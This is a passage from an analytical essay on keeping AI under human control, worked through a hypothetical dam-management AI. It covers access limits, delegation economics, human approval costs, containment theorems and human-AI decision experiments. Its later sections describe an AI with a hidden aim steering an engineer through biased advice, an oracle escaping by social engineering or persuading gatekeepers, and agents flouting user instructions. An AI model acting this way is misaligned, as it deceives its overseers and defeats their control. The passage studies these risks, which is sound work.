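An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, with a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's main example is an assistant that reads incoming email, can search the user's private messages and can send replies. Its owner could let it read only email from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each reply to an untrusted recipient.

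A flood AI that read residents' messages and operated the gates would have all three properties. Meta's solution resembles the looser version of Biba's policy, since an AI that has read something untrusted can no longer freely change something important. The agency could let the AI either read residents' messages or control the gates automatically. If the AI did both, an engineer would have to approve the gate commands.

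The rule does not restrict all write access. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that changes a company's live systems with little human intervention, which the rule allows because the company filters out untrusted input. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. A flood AI that read only the agency's own gauges would satisfy the rule but could still shut the gates because of a faulty sensor, so the agency would also need fixed bounds or a similar safeguard.

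### Why read-only access is hard to guarantee

Reading data often involves sending a message. To look up the rainfall on a weather service's website, the flood AI must send a request to a computer that the agency doesn't own. Meta therefore treats web requests as outside communication. In its example of a travel assistant, the agent may visit only web addresses that come from trusted sources, not addresses it has composed itself.

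A request can also change the system that receives it. Ang and colleagues describe a single web request that starts background jobs, writes files and alters a database. IMDA points out that an agent may disrupt an outside service by sending it too many requests. An administrator therefore has to know what a service does with a request before labeling the connection "read-only".

The AI's output may also lead to a change indirectly, such as when a program imports its report into the official archive every night. The people who set up that import may not know about the restriction on the AI. IMDA recommends *taint tracing*, mapping an organisation's workflows to see how untrusted data could move through them. At the flood agency, someone would have to trace the AI's forecasts to every spreadsheet, display and controller that used them, and repeat this whenever a colleague added another.

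Lampson accepted that closing every channel might cost too much, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit the amount instead. He also proposed that the customer, rather than the confined program, determine what goes into each channel left open. The agency could do this by having a separate program download a fixed list of weather pages every ten minutes and letting the AI read only the copies. The requests would then contain nothing that the AI had chosen. But the AI couldn't consult a gauge that wasn't on the list, even if a landslide upstream had just made it the most important one in the valley.

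## The case for letting AI decide and act

Each of these restrictions does some harm when the flood agency's AI is right. The engineer may refuse a good release, or a draft may go out of date while it waits for her. People who want AI to decide expect this harm to grow as AI improves, until keeping a person in charge does more harm than it prevents. Decades ago, economists were already studying a version of this choice, in which a manager either takes advice from a better-informed subordinate or lets him decide.

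### When it pays to hand over the decision

As far as the engineer can tell, tonight's best release is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 cubic metres a second. The AI can calculate the best figure exactly, but its developers trained it to weigh floods more heavily than droughts, so the release it scores highest is always 10 cubic metres a second more than the agency would want.

In an economist's model, the range is 0 to 1, the AI's bias is b = 0.1, and the agency's loss is the square of the error, so a large mistake counts for much more than a small one. If the AI decides, every release is 0.1 too high and the loss is b², or 0.01. If the engineer ignores the AI, her best choice is to release 0.5 every time, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

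She can't beat both by asking the AI for its figure and subtracting 10 if the AI expects her to do this, because it would add 20, she would learn to subtract 20, and so on. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a biased adviser can credibly communicate, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

With b at 0.1, there are at most two ranges. The AI says "low" if the best release is below 30 and "high" if it is above 30. The engineer then releases 15 or 65, the middle of the range the AI reported. When the best release is exactly 30, the AI prefers 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65. Below 30 the AI does better by saying "low" and above 30 by saying "high", so the engineer can believe either word.

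Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give the general formulas. Each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, so N ranges fit only if b is less than 1/(2N(N - 1)). The average loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² - 1)/3

The first term is what the loss would be if the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal widths. With two ranges and b at 0.1, the total is 0.021 + 0.010, or about 0.031. The agency's loss is therefore about three times as large when it asks for advice as when it lets the AI decide.

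If the AI's preferred release is 30 cubic metres a second too high (b = 0.3), the engineer should instead keep the decision and release 50. She has no reason to believe anything the AI reports at that bias, because even a report of which of two ranges applies is credible only if b is below 0.25. Her expected loss is 0.083 if she ignores the AI, compared with 0.09 if she delegates.

The agency can also let the AI decide within a ceiling. Jain and Roy show that the best ceiling is 1 - b, which gives a loss of b² - (4/3)b³. With b at 0.3, the AI could release up to 70. It would still choose 60 when 30 was best, but when 60 was best it could release only 70 instead of 90.

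| Arrangement | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The AI decides, up to the best ceiling | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| The engineer decides after hearing the AI | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The engineer ignores the AI | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that a manager does better to delegate than to ask for advice unless the conflict of interest is too large compared with her own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the manager worse off unless the conflict is extreme. One likely reason is that a subordinate who expects a veto proposes whatever will get approved, which tells the manager less than his free choice would. (The veto in the off-switch game did better because the robot there cared only about the person's benefit.)

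This argument for letting AI decide is strong because it doesn't require the AI's aims to match the agency's exactly. The AI's bias only has to be small compared with what the engineer doesn't know. If AI systems come to understand rivers, markets or diseases much better than people do, that condition becomes easier to meet.

### When listening works better than the model predicts

The theoretical model assumes that the adviser misleads its listener whenever it benefits from doing so. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models in the adviser's position and found that they mostly didn't do this. With biases from 0.01 to 0.12, the language models tended to state the true value plus their bias. Their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the theory allows, and telling them to maximise their own payoff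 made almost no difference.

An engineer with such an adviser could subtract 10 and get nearly the right answer, which is better than delegating the decision. But she would have to know how much to subtract. In the experiment, the software that interpreted the messages learned its correction from the true values, which the agency could get only by checking past storms. The models may also not stay candid. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory called for, the reasoning models named the correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, so they could be strategically vague when prompted.

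Taking advice can also work better than delegating because it can change what the adviser chooses to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who can investigate what suits himself or what suits his manager. If she delegates the decision, he investigates only what suits himself. If she keeps it, she discounts advice based on such research, which in some cases leads him to gather information equally useful to both. In those cases, taking advice outperforms delegating. For the flood agency, this matters most if the AI decides which data to collect.

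A go-between may also help. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official through a senior one with the opposite bias, and finds that this works better than delegating for some levels of disagreement. The agency might use a second AI that puts more weight on saving water as its go-between, but it would then have two biases to measure.

### When nobody knows the AI's bias

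All these comparisons assume that the engineer knows b. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call this assumption unrealistic for AI systems. It matters because the loss from delegating grows with the square of the bias. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that b is 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance that it is 5, and that the dam's gates are large enough to release 500 cubic metres a second too much. The expected loss from delegating is then about 0.26, almost all of it due to the 1 per cent chance of the larger bias. This is more than three times the loss from ignoring the AI.

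That is the main reason people who would delegate to a biased accountant may refuse to delegate to an advanced AI. They have a rough idea of what an accountant might want and how much he could take. Critics of AI decision-making argue that no one can make the same estimate for a system whose aims its developers can't inspect.

A bias may also appear only in some circumstances. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes personal AI agents that recommend more expensive products when they infer that the user is wealthy, even if the user has told them not to. A tester with a modest income might never notice this bias.

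People's guesses about what an AI would choose aren't very reliable. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make choices about risk, money now versus later, and sharing, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. People also tended to predict that the AI would choose as they had, and the study found no evidence that experience with AI made them more accurate. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may match people's expectations better, but people could easily keep assuming that an AI shares their preferences.

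In their theoretical model, this mistake leads people to delegate too much. A better AI can even leave them worse off, because some people hand over decisions they should still make themselves.

Supporters of delegation can reply that an agency doesn't have to hand over every decision. Herrmann and colleagues find that delegating every possible decision makes sense only if the AI's values almost perfectly match one's own, but delegating a particular kind of decision can make sense even if the match is quite poor. In one of their examples, a person who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely will have to accept or refuse a bet on it at a price she doesn't yet know. An AI will estimate the chance at either 60 or 40 per cent, and she believes these estimates are far too cautious because it always rains after the first and never after the second. Letting the AI bet for her never makes her worse off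 on average, whatever the price. But if a ticket that pays a dollar for rain costs 90 cents, the AI would refuse it even when its estimate is 60 per cent and she would be certain of winning.

The agency could therefore begin with decisions that it can reverse, such as staff rotas or the order of pump inspections. Suppose the engineers later review 100 independent decisions and judge that the AI's figures were too high by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 20. They would then know the average bias to within about 4 either way. But they would have measured it only on those decisions, and would still know little about how the AI would behave in a once-in-a-century flood.

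Delegation can be hard to reverse even if each decision is easy to reverse. After five years without practice, the engineers may no longer know how to operate the dam during a storm. The agency would have to give them regular practice, which would use up some of the savings.

A ceiling offers some protection even without an accurate estimate of b. If the AI can release no more than 70, a constant upward bias of any size causes an average loss of at most about 0.123. That is larger than the loss from ignoring the AI, but much smaller than the loss from releasing 500 too much. The ceiling wouldn't stop an AI from holding back too much water, so the agency would also need a minimum release. It would need limits on anything else the AI could change too, and someone would have to think of each one.

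### Why tools might turn into agents

Even if an agency prefers an AI that only gives advice, it may come under pressure to buy one that acts. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the best-known argument for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern thinks that people who build and buy AI face this pressure because systems able to act will earn more than advisory ones and also become more intelligent.

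The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can gain from speeding up one step. If the flood AI takes five minutes to plan a release and the engineer takes five minutes to review it, an AI that planned instantly would only halve the total time. Removing the engineer would also halve it. But if a better AI plans in one second, the process takes 301 seconds with her and one second without her. So as the AI gets faster, the agency saves a larger share of the total time by removing her, even though she is no slower than before.

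Gwern thinks something similar happens with mistakes. In advanced chess, where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. This is good evidence for a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, but weaker evidence for the reservoir, where people disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

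He also questions whether airline pilots still make flying safer, since human error now causes most accidents. But that statistic leaves out the accidents pilots prevented, so it can't show whether they make flying safer overall. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the general claim a firmer basis. In its model, AI alone eventually beats a person using its advice if the AI keeps improving and the person doesn't get better at using it. The person in the model counts the same evidence twice, once from her own knowledge and again when the AI repeats it, so training her to notice the overlap would delay the point at which AI alone does better.

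The other half of Gwern's argument is that systems learn better when they can act. A collection of random robot-arm movements may not contain a single successful grip, so a system that only studies the recordings may have no success to imitate. A system that controls the arm can try a movement, see how close it came and adjust the next attempt. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Even an image classifier trained on 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat would learn faster if it could ask for more pictures of cats.

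Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. An agent can always choose only to communicate, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when to stop acting. The proof covers only how well the best agent could perform, but an agency choosing software has to consider the damage its actual agent could do by acting at the wrong moment.

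The learning argument is a weaker objection to limits on write access than it first appears, because an AI can learn from experiments without write access to real systems. AlphaGo played against itself, and a classifier can request cat pictures from a collection its developers have approved. The flood AI could practise millions of releases in a simulator and have read-only access to the real dam. Where the simulator is wrong, engineers could make a small test release and give the AI the results. Towns downstream would probably prefer this to letting the AI experiment freely on the river, even though it would learn more slowly. Even with read-only access, training by trial and error may produce the goal-seeking behaviour that designers of oracles want to avoid.

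Gwern admits that law, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, and he links to Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that narrow tools will win economically anyway. Gwern seems to have been right so far about the commercial pressure. AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It page by critics who think building agents is dangerous.

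### Decisions that are over before anyone can review them

An airbag deploys without the driver's approval because her head would hit the steering wheel before she could read the request. When a person can't respond in time, requiring her approval amounts to deciding not to act, and supporters of AI decisions can fairly ask who would choose that.

Engineers decide years in advance when an airbag will open, by choosing the force that triggers it. The agency could set similar limits for a sudden surge in the river. The AI could open the gates to release up to 60 cubic metres a second without asking, but it would have to sound the siren first and call the engineer if that flow wasn't enough. The engineer and the board could debate these limits before any surge. The delegation model supports this approach because a ceiling does better than either full delegation or no delegation when b is 0.3.

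Like any fixed limit, 60 may be far too low in an emergency that nobody foresaw, such as a landslide that sends a wave into the reservoir, and the engineer may have no time to raise it. The agency has to choose between a wider limit, which allows a larger mistake on all other nights, and a narrower one that would be too low in the landslide. Someone who trusts the AI's judgement in strange situations will want the wider limit, though the agency has the least evidence about its judgement in those situations.

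In financial trading, firms need speed because their competitors are fast. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If human review takes half the time needed to make a trade, even a perfect algorithm can only double the firm's speed. He is therefore not surprised by the disaster at the trading firm Knight Capital, because no profitable high-frequency firm could keep many people in its process, and those it had would struggle to find a fault before the losses mounted. However, investors have no obvious need for trades at that speed. If a regulator made every firm wait, no firm would lose business to a faster rival.

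### The cost of asking for approval

A city might make 10,000 small decisions a day about street lights, bin collections and bus timetables. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 42 people working eight hours a day. If the AI gets one decision in a thousand wrong and the reviewers catch half of these errors, they catch five a day, and each takes more than eight working days of review to find. That much work is worthwhile to stop an error that would have closed a hospital road, but not one that would have delayed a street light repair.

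Individual users face the same problem. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published by Understanding AI, describes how its writer grew tired of approving commands from Claude Code, a programming agent. He gave it blanket permission for many common ones, since the agent wasn't much use to him if he had to manage every step.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman expects this pressure to reach whole institutions. He assumed for his talk that developers had largely solved the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. If AI outperforms people at nearly every job, he argued, there will be strong economic incentives to let it run companies. AI managers would think faster than people and wouldn't need the same motivation or pay. AI might come to run militaries and governments too.

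He mentioned two ways to keep people in control: slowing development, and avoiding risky kinds of training, such as rewarding an AI for success over long periods. He then proposed a third, which he called a leash. The AI would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks, not just click "OK". The AI might need to teach her the background and even give her a quiz.

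A consequential action might be a payment above a certain size or a decision to fire somebody. Most of the city's 10,000 daily decisions would go ahead without review, leaving reviewers time for the few consequential ones. Schulman also thought developers could start at once, since an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password would help protect its user from fraud.

The leash has obvious weaknesses, and Schulman himself called the idea "deeply flawed". The AI would enforce the rule on itself. A separate gateway would be more reliable, but it couldn't check whether the person had understood the explanation. The AI would also both teach the person and test them, so if it left the stranded fish out of the lesson, they wouldn't appear in the quiz either.

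Schulman expected heavy pressure to drop the human approval requirement because it slows everything down. But he thought its most serious flaw was that regulators might impose it too often. New York's subway still has conductors, he said, because their union lobbied to keep them, and workers in every other occupation could ask for similar protection. People would then lose many of the benefits of AI because of approvals that protect jobs but do little for safety.

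### Rules for every competitor

Suppose two firms trade electricity overnight. If both have a person review their trades, each makes 10 a night. If only one drops its reviewer, it makes 15 and its rival makes 2. If both drop their reviewers, each makes 8. Each firm makes more without a reviewer whatever the other does, so both drop theirs and make 8 instead of 10. This illustrates the competition argument that firms may remove people from decisions even when the firms themselves end up worse off.

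A fine of 7 for trading without a reviewer leads both firms to keep their reviewers, because dropping the reviewer now yields 8 instead of 15 if the rival keeps its own, and 1 instead of 8 if the rival drops it too. But if inspectors catch only half the violations, the expected fine is 3.5, and a firm that breaks the rule while its rival obeys expects 11.5. The rule therefore works only if inspectors detect violations often enough.

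*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a post signed Steve, uses competition as an argument for limiting AI. It argues that someone will always be able to build a more powerful and less safe AI, so society will have to agree on a limit at some point and may as well do so while AI is still an oracle that only answers questions. A rule that advanced AI may only display output on a screen is simple, and an outside auditor might be able to check it. Deciding whether an agent is cautious enough would be much harder. A rogue employee could also turn off an agent's habit of asking permission fairly easily, whereas converting an oracle into an agent should take more work. The author has since added a note that the post is old, contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking, but the arguments can be judged without his endorsement.

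One reader of the post pointed out that a company that has gained from each upgrade will insist that the next one is still ordinary software, especially if a competitor is about to install it. The proposed rule applies only to very general AI and allows narrow automated systems, so regulators would have to define the boundary between them. Another reader suggested controlling access to supercomputers, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from few factories, but warned that unused computing power might then pile up and allow sudden progress later.

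Governments can't easily fine one another as they can electricity traders. A country that required human approval in its own armed forces would need some way to check whether its rivals did the same. This would be harder than checking for missile silos, which it could perhaps photograph from space, because a photograph wouldn't show whether an officer had read the recommendation before approving it.

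## The case that neither safeguard would hold against a far more capable system

Suppose every company and government agreed to leave final decisions to people and to keep AI away from gates, records and networks. Some of the people most worried about advanced AI think the agreement would stop protecting anyone once an AI became far more capable than its users. They argue that people who follow an AI's advice already give it a way to act on the world.

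### The objection in four premises

1. Useful advice changes what people do.
2. An adviser far more capable than its users can foresee those changes.
3. Its users can't check all the reasons behind its advice.
4. The adviser has aims that would harm its users.

If all four are true, the adviser can pursue its harmful aims through advice alone.

Suppose the flood AI has acquired the aim of keeping the lake low, regardless of the summer water supply. It has no write access, and the duty engineer makes every decision. Each week it recommends releasing slightly more water than the forecast justifies, and supports the recommendation with simulations she has no time to repeat. By August the farmers have no water. She gave every order herself and the AI changed no settings, so neither safeguard failed in the ordinary sense.

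Stuart Armstrong favours building oracles, but in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* he accepts most of this objection. He considers *social engineering*, or manipulating people to get past security, an oracle's most dangerous tool. He asks readers to imagine the oracle as a committee of extremely smart and convincing people working together perfectly at high speed. Such an oracle could guess each keeper's weaknesses and exploit rivalries inside an institution. Well-meaning keepers would also be vulnerable, because it could offer an altruist a world without poverty or war.

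Armstrong also worries that an oracle might become so important to the economy that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". This seems the more ordinary danger, since it requires no trickery. An agency whose engineers had forgotten how to run its dam would still have the right to reject the AI's advice, but would be afraid to do so.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more broadly that an AI sealed off completely would be "safe, but useless", because nobody could use it to cure cancer. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that people could seal an AI off this way, for example by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete.

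To get some benefit from the AI, the developers might let it talk to one person, whom Yudkowsky and Soares call Alice. If the developers want inventions that no human could have designed, Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI then has arms and legs, and "we call those arms and legs 'Alice.'" Their argument works even if Alice is impossible to manipulate, because she only has to do the job the developers gave her. They add that readers often mistake it for a claim that a clever AI could manipulate any gatekeeper, which they think is probably true.

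Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers will try to confine AI, given the commercial pressure to connect it to the internet and to people's email. Unauthorised access by AI agents in 2026 makes this doubt harder to dismiss, but a rule that bound every competitor could relieve the pressure. The rule wouldn't help in Alice's case if it still let her follow instructions she couldn't understand.

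### Five unpublished games

The best-known evidence that an AI could persuade someone to release it from confinement comes from games in which a person played the AI. Yudkowsky described the first two on a web page in 2002. He played the AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they talked by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper didn't release the AI, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky persuaded three of five gatekeepers. Yudkowsky has since said he lost the last two games, which he played for much larger sums.

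Yudkowsky's rules forbid either player to reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. He argues that if people knew what had happened to a gatekeeper, they would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. That may be true, but the secrecy also keeps anyone from checking whether the winning argument would persuade anyone outside a game. Published accounts don't seem to agree on the stakes. According to the 2002 page, Yudkowsky would pay if he failed, while the book's website describes a game in which the gatekeeper staked $20 and Yudkowsky staked nothing.

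Three successes against five gatekeepers would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of careful people. They were not, because Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who wanted to confine advanced AI and couldn't imagine how it might persuade them. The gatekeepers also knew that no real AI would go free, so one might have given in out of curiosity, or to make others take the danger seriously. On the other hand, Yudkowsky was only human, and under the rules he wrote after the second game, the AI player can't offer the gatekeeper any real reward.

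Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and researchers have since measured AI persuasion in experiments. The games also don't test the argument about Alice, because under his written rules the AI wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases it. Alice can do all the harm by following instructions while the AI stays confined.

### The computability theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves mathematically that no test can correctly determine, for every possible computer program, whether it will harm people.

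Their proof relies on the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test can always tell which. Suppose such a test existed. Someone could then write a program, Q, that takes the text of any program and uses the test to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. Q runs for ever if the answer is "yes" and stops if it is "no". Given its own text, Q therefore does the opposite of what the test predicts, so the test is wrong about Q.

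Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem:

1. Assume that there is a perfect test, Harm(R, D), which returns TRUE if running program R on input D harms people and FALSE if it doesn't.
2. Choose any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful.
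4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful part only if T finishes. It therefore harms people if T finishes and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Apply the harm test to HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
6. This works for every T and I, so the harm test solves the halting problem. Turing proved that no test can do that, so a perfect harm test can't exist.

For example, T might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. The harmful part might open every gate on the dam. To show that this program is safe, the test would have to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

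Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that its input from the world could include any program. A perfect check on the machine would therefore have to work for every program, which the theorem rules out. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the *containment problem*, which they define as stopping the machine whenever it would harm people and letting it act whenever it would not.

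### What the theorem leaves open

That definition is demanding partly because it requires the test to allow everything harmless. The theorem rules out a test that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones, but it allows one that blocks every harmful program and many harmless ones too. An agency could run only programs it had proved safe, and refuse HaltHarm because it couldn't tell whether T would finish.

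In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says the result makes the containment algorithm "unusable". That is fair for an algorithm that must always reach the right answer. But an agency can refuse any program that its test hasn't cleared within a set time, such as an hour. It would lose some useful programs this way, though fewer with a better test.

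The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but it rejected the paper's conclusion in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It argues that engineers don't need a test that works for every possible program, because they want to know about the one they are writing. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary.

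Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They make a similar point with the busy beaver problem, which is to find the most symbols a program of a given size can write before it stops. No single method solves it for every size, but researchers have solved it for small ones. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this helps with superintelligence, because a machine restricted enough to verify couldn't tackle epidemics or climate change. That may be right, but it is a judgement about which machines would be useful, and the theorem doesn't prove it.

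The claims in the later version of the paper are also weaker than those Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made in the 2016 version. The later version describes only "total" containment as impossible, and adds that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

People already work with others whose behavior they can't guarantee. Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca compared controlling an AI of human ability with controlling a human being in all circumstances. The agency can't prove that its engineer will never flood a town on purpose, but it employs her anyway, limits which gates she can open alone and has colleagues check her work. The comparison becomes less reassuring as the AI's abilities surpass those of the people who would check its work.

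The theorem matters even less for an AI that only gives advice. "Release 200 cubic metres a second" is a short message, not a program that might run forever. Whether following it does harm depends on the river and the towns, and the engineer would find that hard to predict even if the halting problem were easy to solve. CSER also warns that the consequences of an AI's actions may be very hard to predict in practice.

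### Which premises depend on capability

Useful advice changes what people do, whether it comes from a superintelligence or a pocket calculator. An agency can reduce this influence by limiting the system to a short list of permitted answers, which Armstrong expects would make a successful manipulation take considerably longer. But if the engineer asks whether it is safe to hold the water tonight, a single false "yes" could flood the towns.

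A more capable adviser is better at predicting how people will react, but some reactions are easy to predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that news apps already manipulate users in a weak sense, by choosing stories that reinforce the users' views. It also takes little skill to predict that an engineer who has accepted the last 400 recommendations will probably accept the next one.

A plan that depends on many people over several years is much harder. If it depends on ten particular reactions and the adviser predicts each correctly with probability 0.9, all ten predictions will be right about 35 per cent of the time. With probability 0.99, that rises to about 90 per cent. An adviser that people consulted daily could revise its plan after each surprise, so it might need less foresight. Armstrong suggests resetting an oracle after each use, which would prevent some kinds of long-term plan.

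Users' ability to check an adviser's reasons depends on the question as well as on the gap in ability. Some answers are hard to find but fairly easy to check. For example, the agency could run the AI's release schedule through its own conventional model of the reservoir, even if its staff would never have thought of it. The check would cover only the effects that the model includes.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a much harder case in mind. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to understanding a machine built by aliens with a powerful incentive to trick people. The agency could refuse to build anything its staff couldn't understand. It would give up those inventions but could still use the release schedule, so "safe, but useless" leaves out a large middle ground. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers are building superintelligence for such inventions and will be under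 pressure to accept instructions they can't check.

Capability alone doesn't give a system harmful aims. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra resources or continued operation can help a system achieve many goals, so it might seek them without hostility towards people. But they add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI wouldn't necessarily seek power or resist intervention. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, an oracle that wants to escape, only because a design that is safe in that case should also be safe in easier ones. Their assumption is therefore not evidence that real systems will have such aims.

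The objection assumes that the system has harmful aims. A disinterested predictor, such as the proposed Scientist AI, would have no aim to pursue through its advice, so its foresight and obscure reasons would be much less alarming if developers could build one that worked. The objection would still apply if a person supplied the harmful aim. For example, the dam's owner might ask an honest predictor which false announcement the public was most likely to believe.

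### What an imperfect barrier is worth

Armstrong thinks it would be too extreme to give up on confinement just because an oracle might persuade someone to let it out. A well-designed physical barrier would leave social engineering as the oracle's only means of escape, and he considers closing off the other routes a definite achievement.

How much that achieves depends on how well persuasion works. Suppose a system has three independent routes to a disaster, one of which is persuasion, and each has a 30 per cent chance of success. If all three are open, the chance of a disaster is about 66 per cent, and closing the other two reduces it to 30. But if persuasion works 95 per cent of the time, closing the other two only reduces the chance from about 98 per cent to 95. Much of the disagreement about confinement is about which case is closer to the truth, and nobody has measured these chances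 for a system far more capable than people.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent disaster needs its own evidence. An AI that misled the engineer, for example, would still have to mislead her colleagues or do its damage before they could respond. Sienicki and Sienicki write that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route, but that other routes may remain open and several safeguards may share the same weakness. If the engineer, her manager and the board all rely on the same AI to understand the river, requiring all three signatures provides little more protection than requiring one.

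In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy considers secure long-term confinement unlikely but hopes barriers will give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. On this view, confinement is more valuable if developers use that time to make AI safer than if they take years without incident as a reason to build more capable systems.

The objection weakens as the gap in ability narrows, because the AI can then foresee less and people can check more. Sienicki and Sienicki represent a similar gap as

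G(t) = C_AI(t) - C_control(t)

where C_AI is the capability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences at time *t*, and C_control is the combined ability of people, institutions and technical systems to understand and restrain them. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate G or identify a safe value for it. Still, the flood agency could narrow its own gap by choosing an AI that forecasts only water levels, or by giving the engineer better simulators and an independent expert to consult.

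A small gap in capability doesn't guarantee control either. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people use them very widely or connect them to important decisions.

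## Do people with AI advice decide better than AI alone?

With existing AI systems, researchers can set a task with known answers and compare the scores of people alone, the AI alone, and people who see the AI's advice before deciding. The results matter to the flood agency because its engineer's veto improves on a good AI only if she rarely rejects good advice or accepts bad advice. Nobody can yet test a human veto on a system far more capable than its users.

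### Two rounds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. To combine results from different tests, the researchers divided each difference in scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary.

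People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of person or AI alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of person or AI alone.

The loss was 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options. On tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. So the flood AI might help more with writing a warning to the towns than with deciding whether to open the gates.

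The result also depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One study in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90 per cent with the AI's help. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right only 55 per cent of the time on their own and 69 per cent with help, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI.

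This is a problem for defenders of the human veto, because the veto improves decisions most when the AI is worse than the person at the task, and few people would propose letting the AI decide in those cases.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The gap was 0.20 after the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results.

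AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agreed with 83 per cent of a sample of decisions about which papers to include. That leaves room for errors, but two nearly separate sets of studies point the same way, which is reassuring. Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

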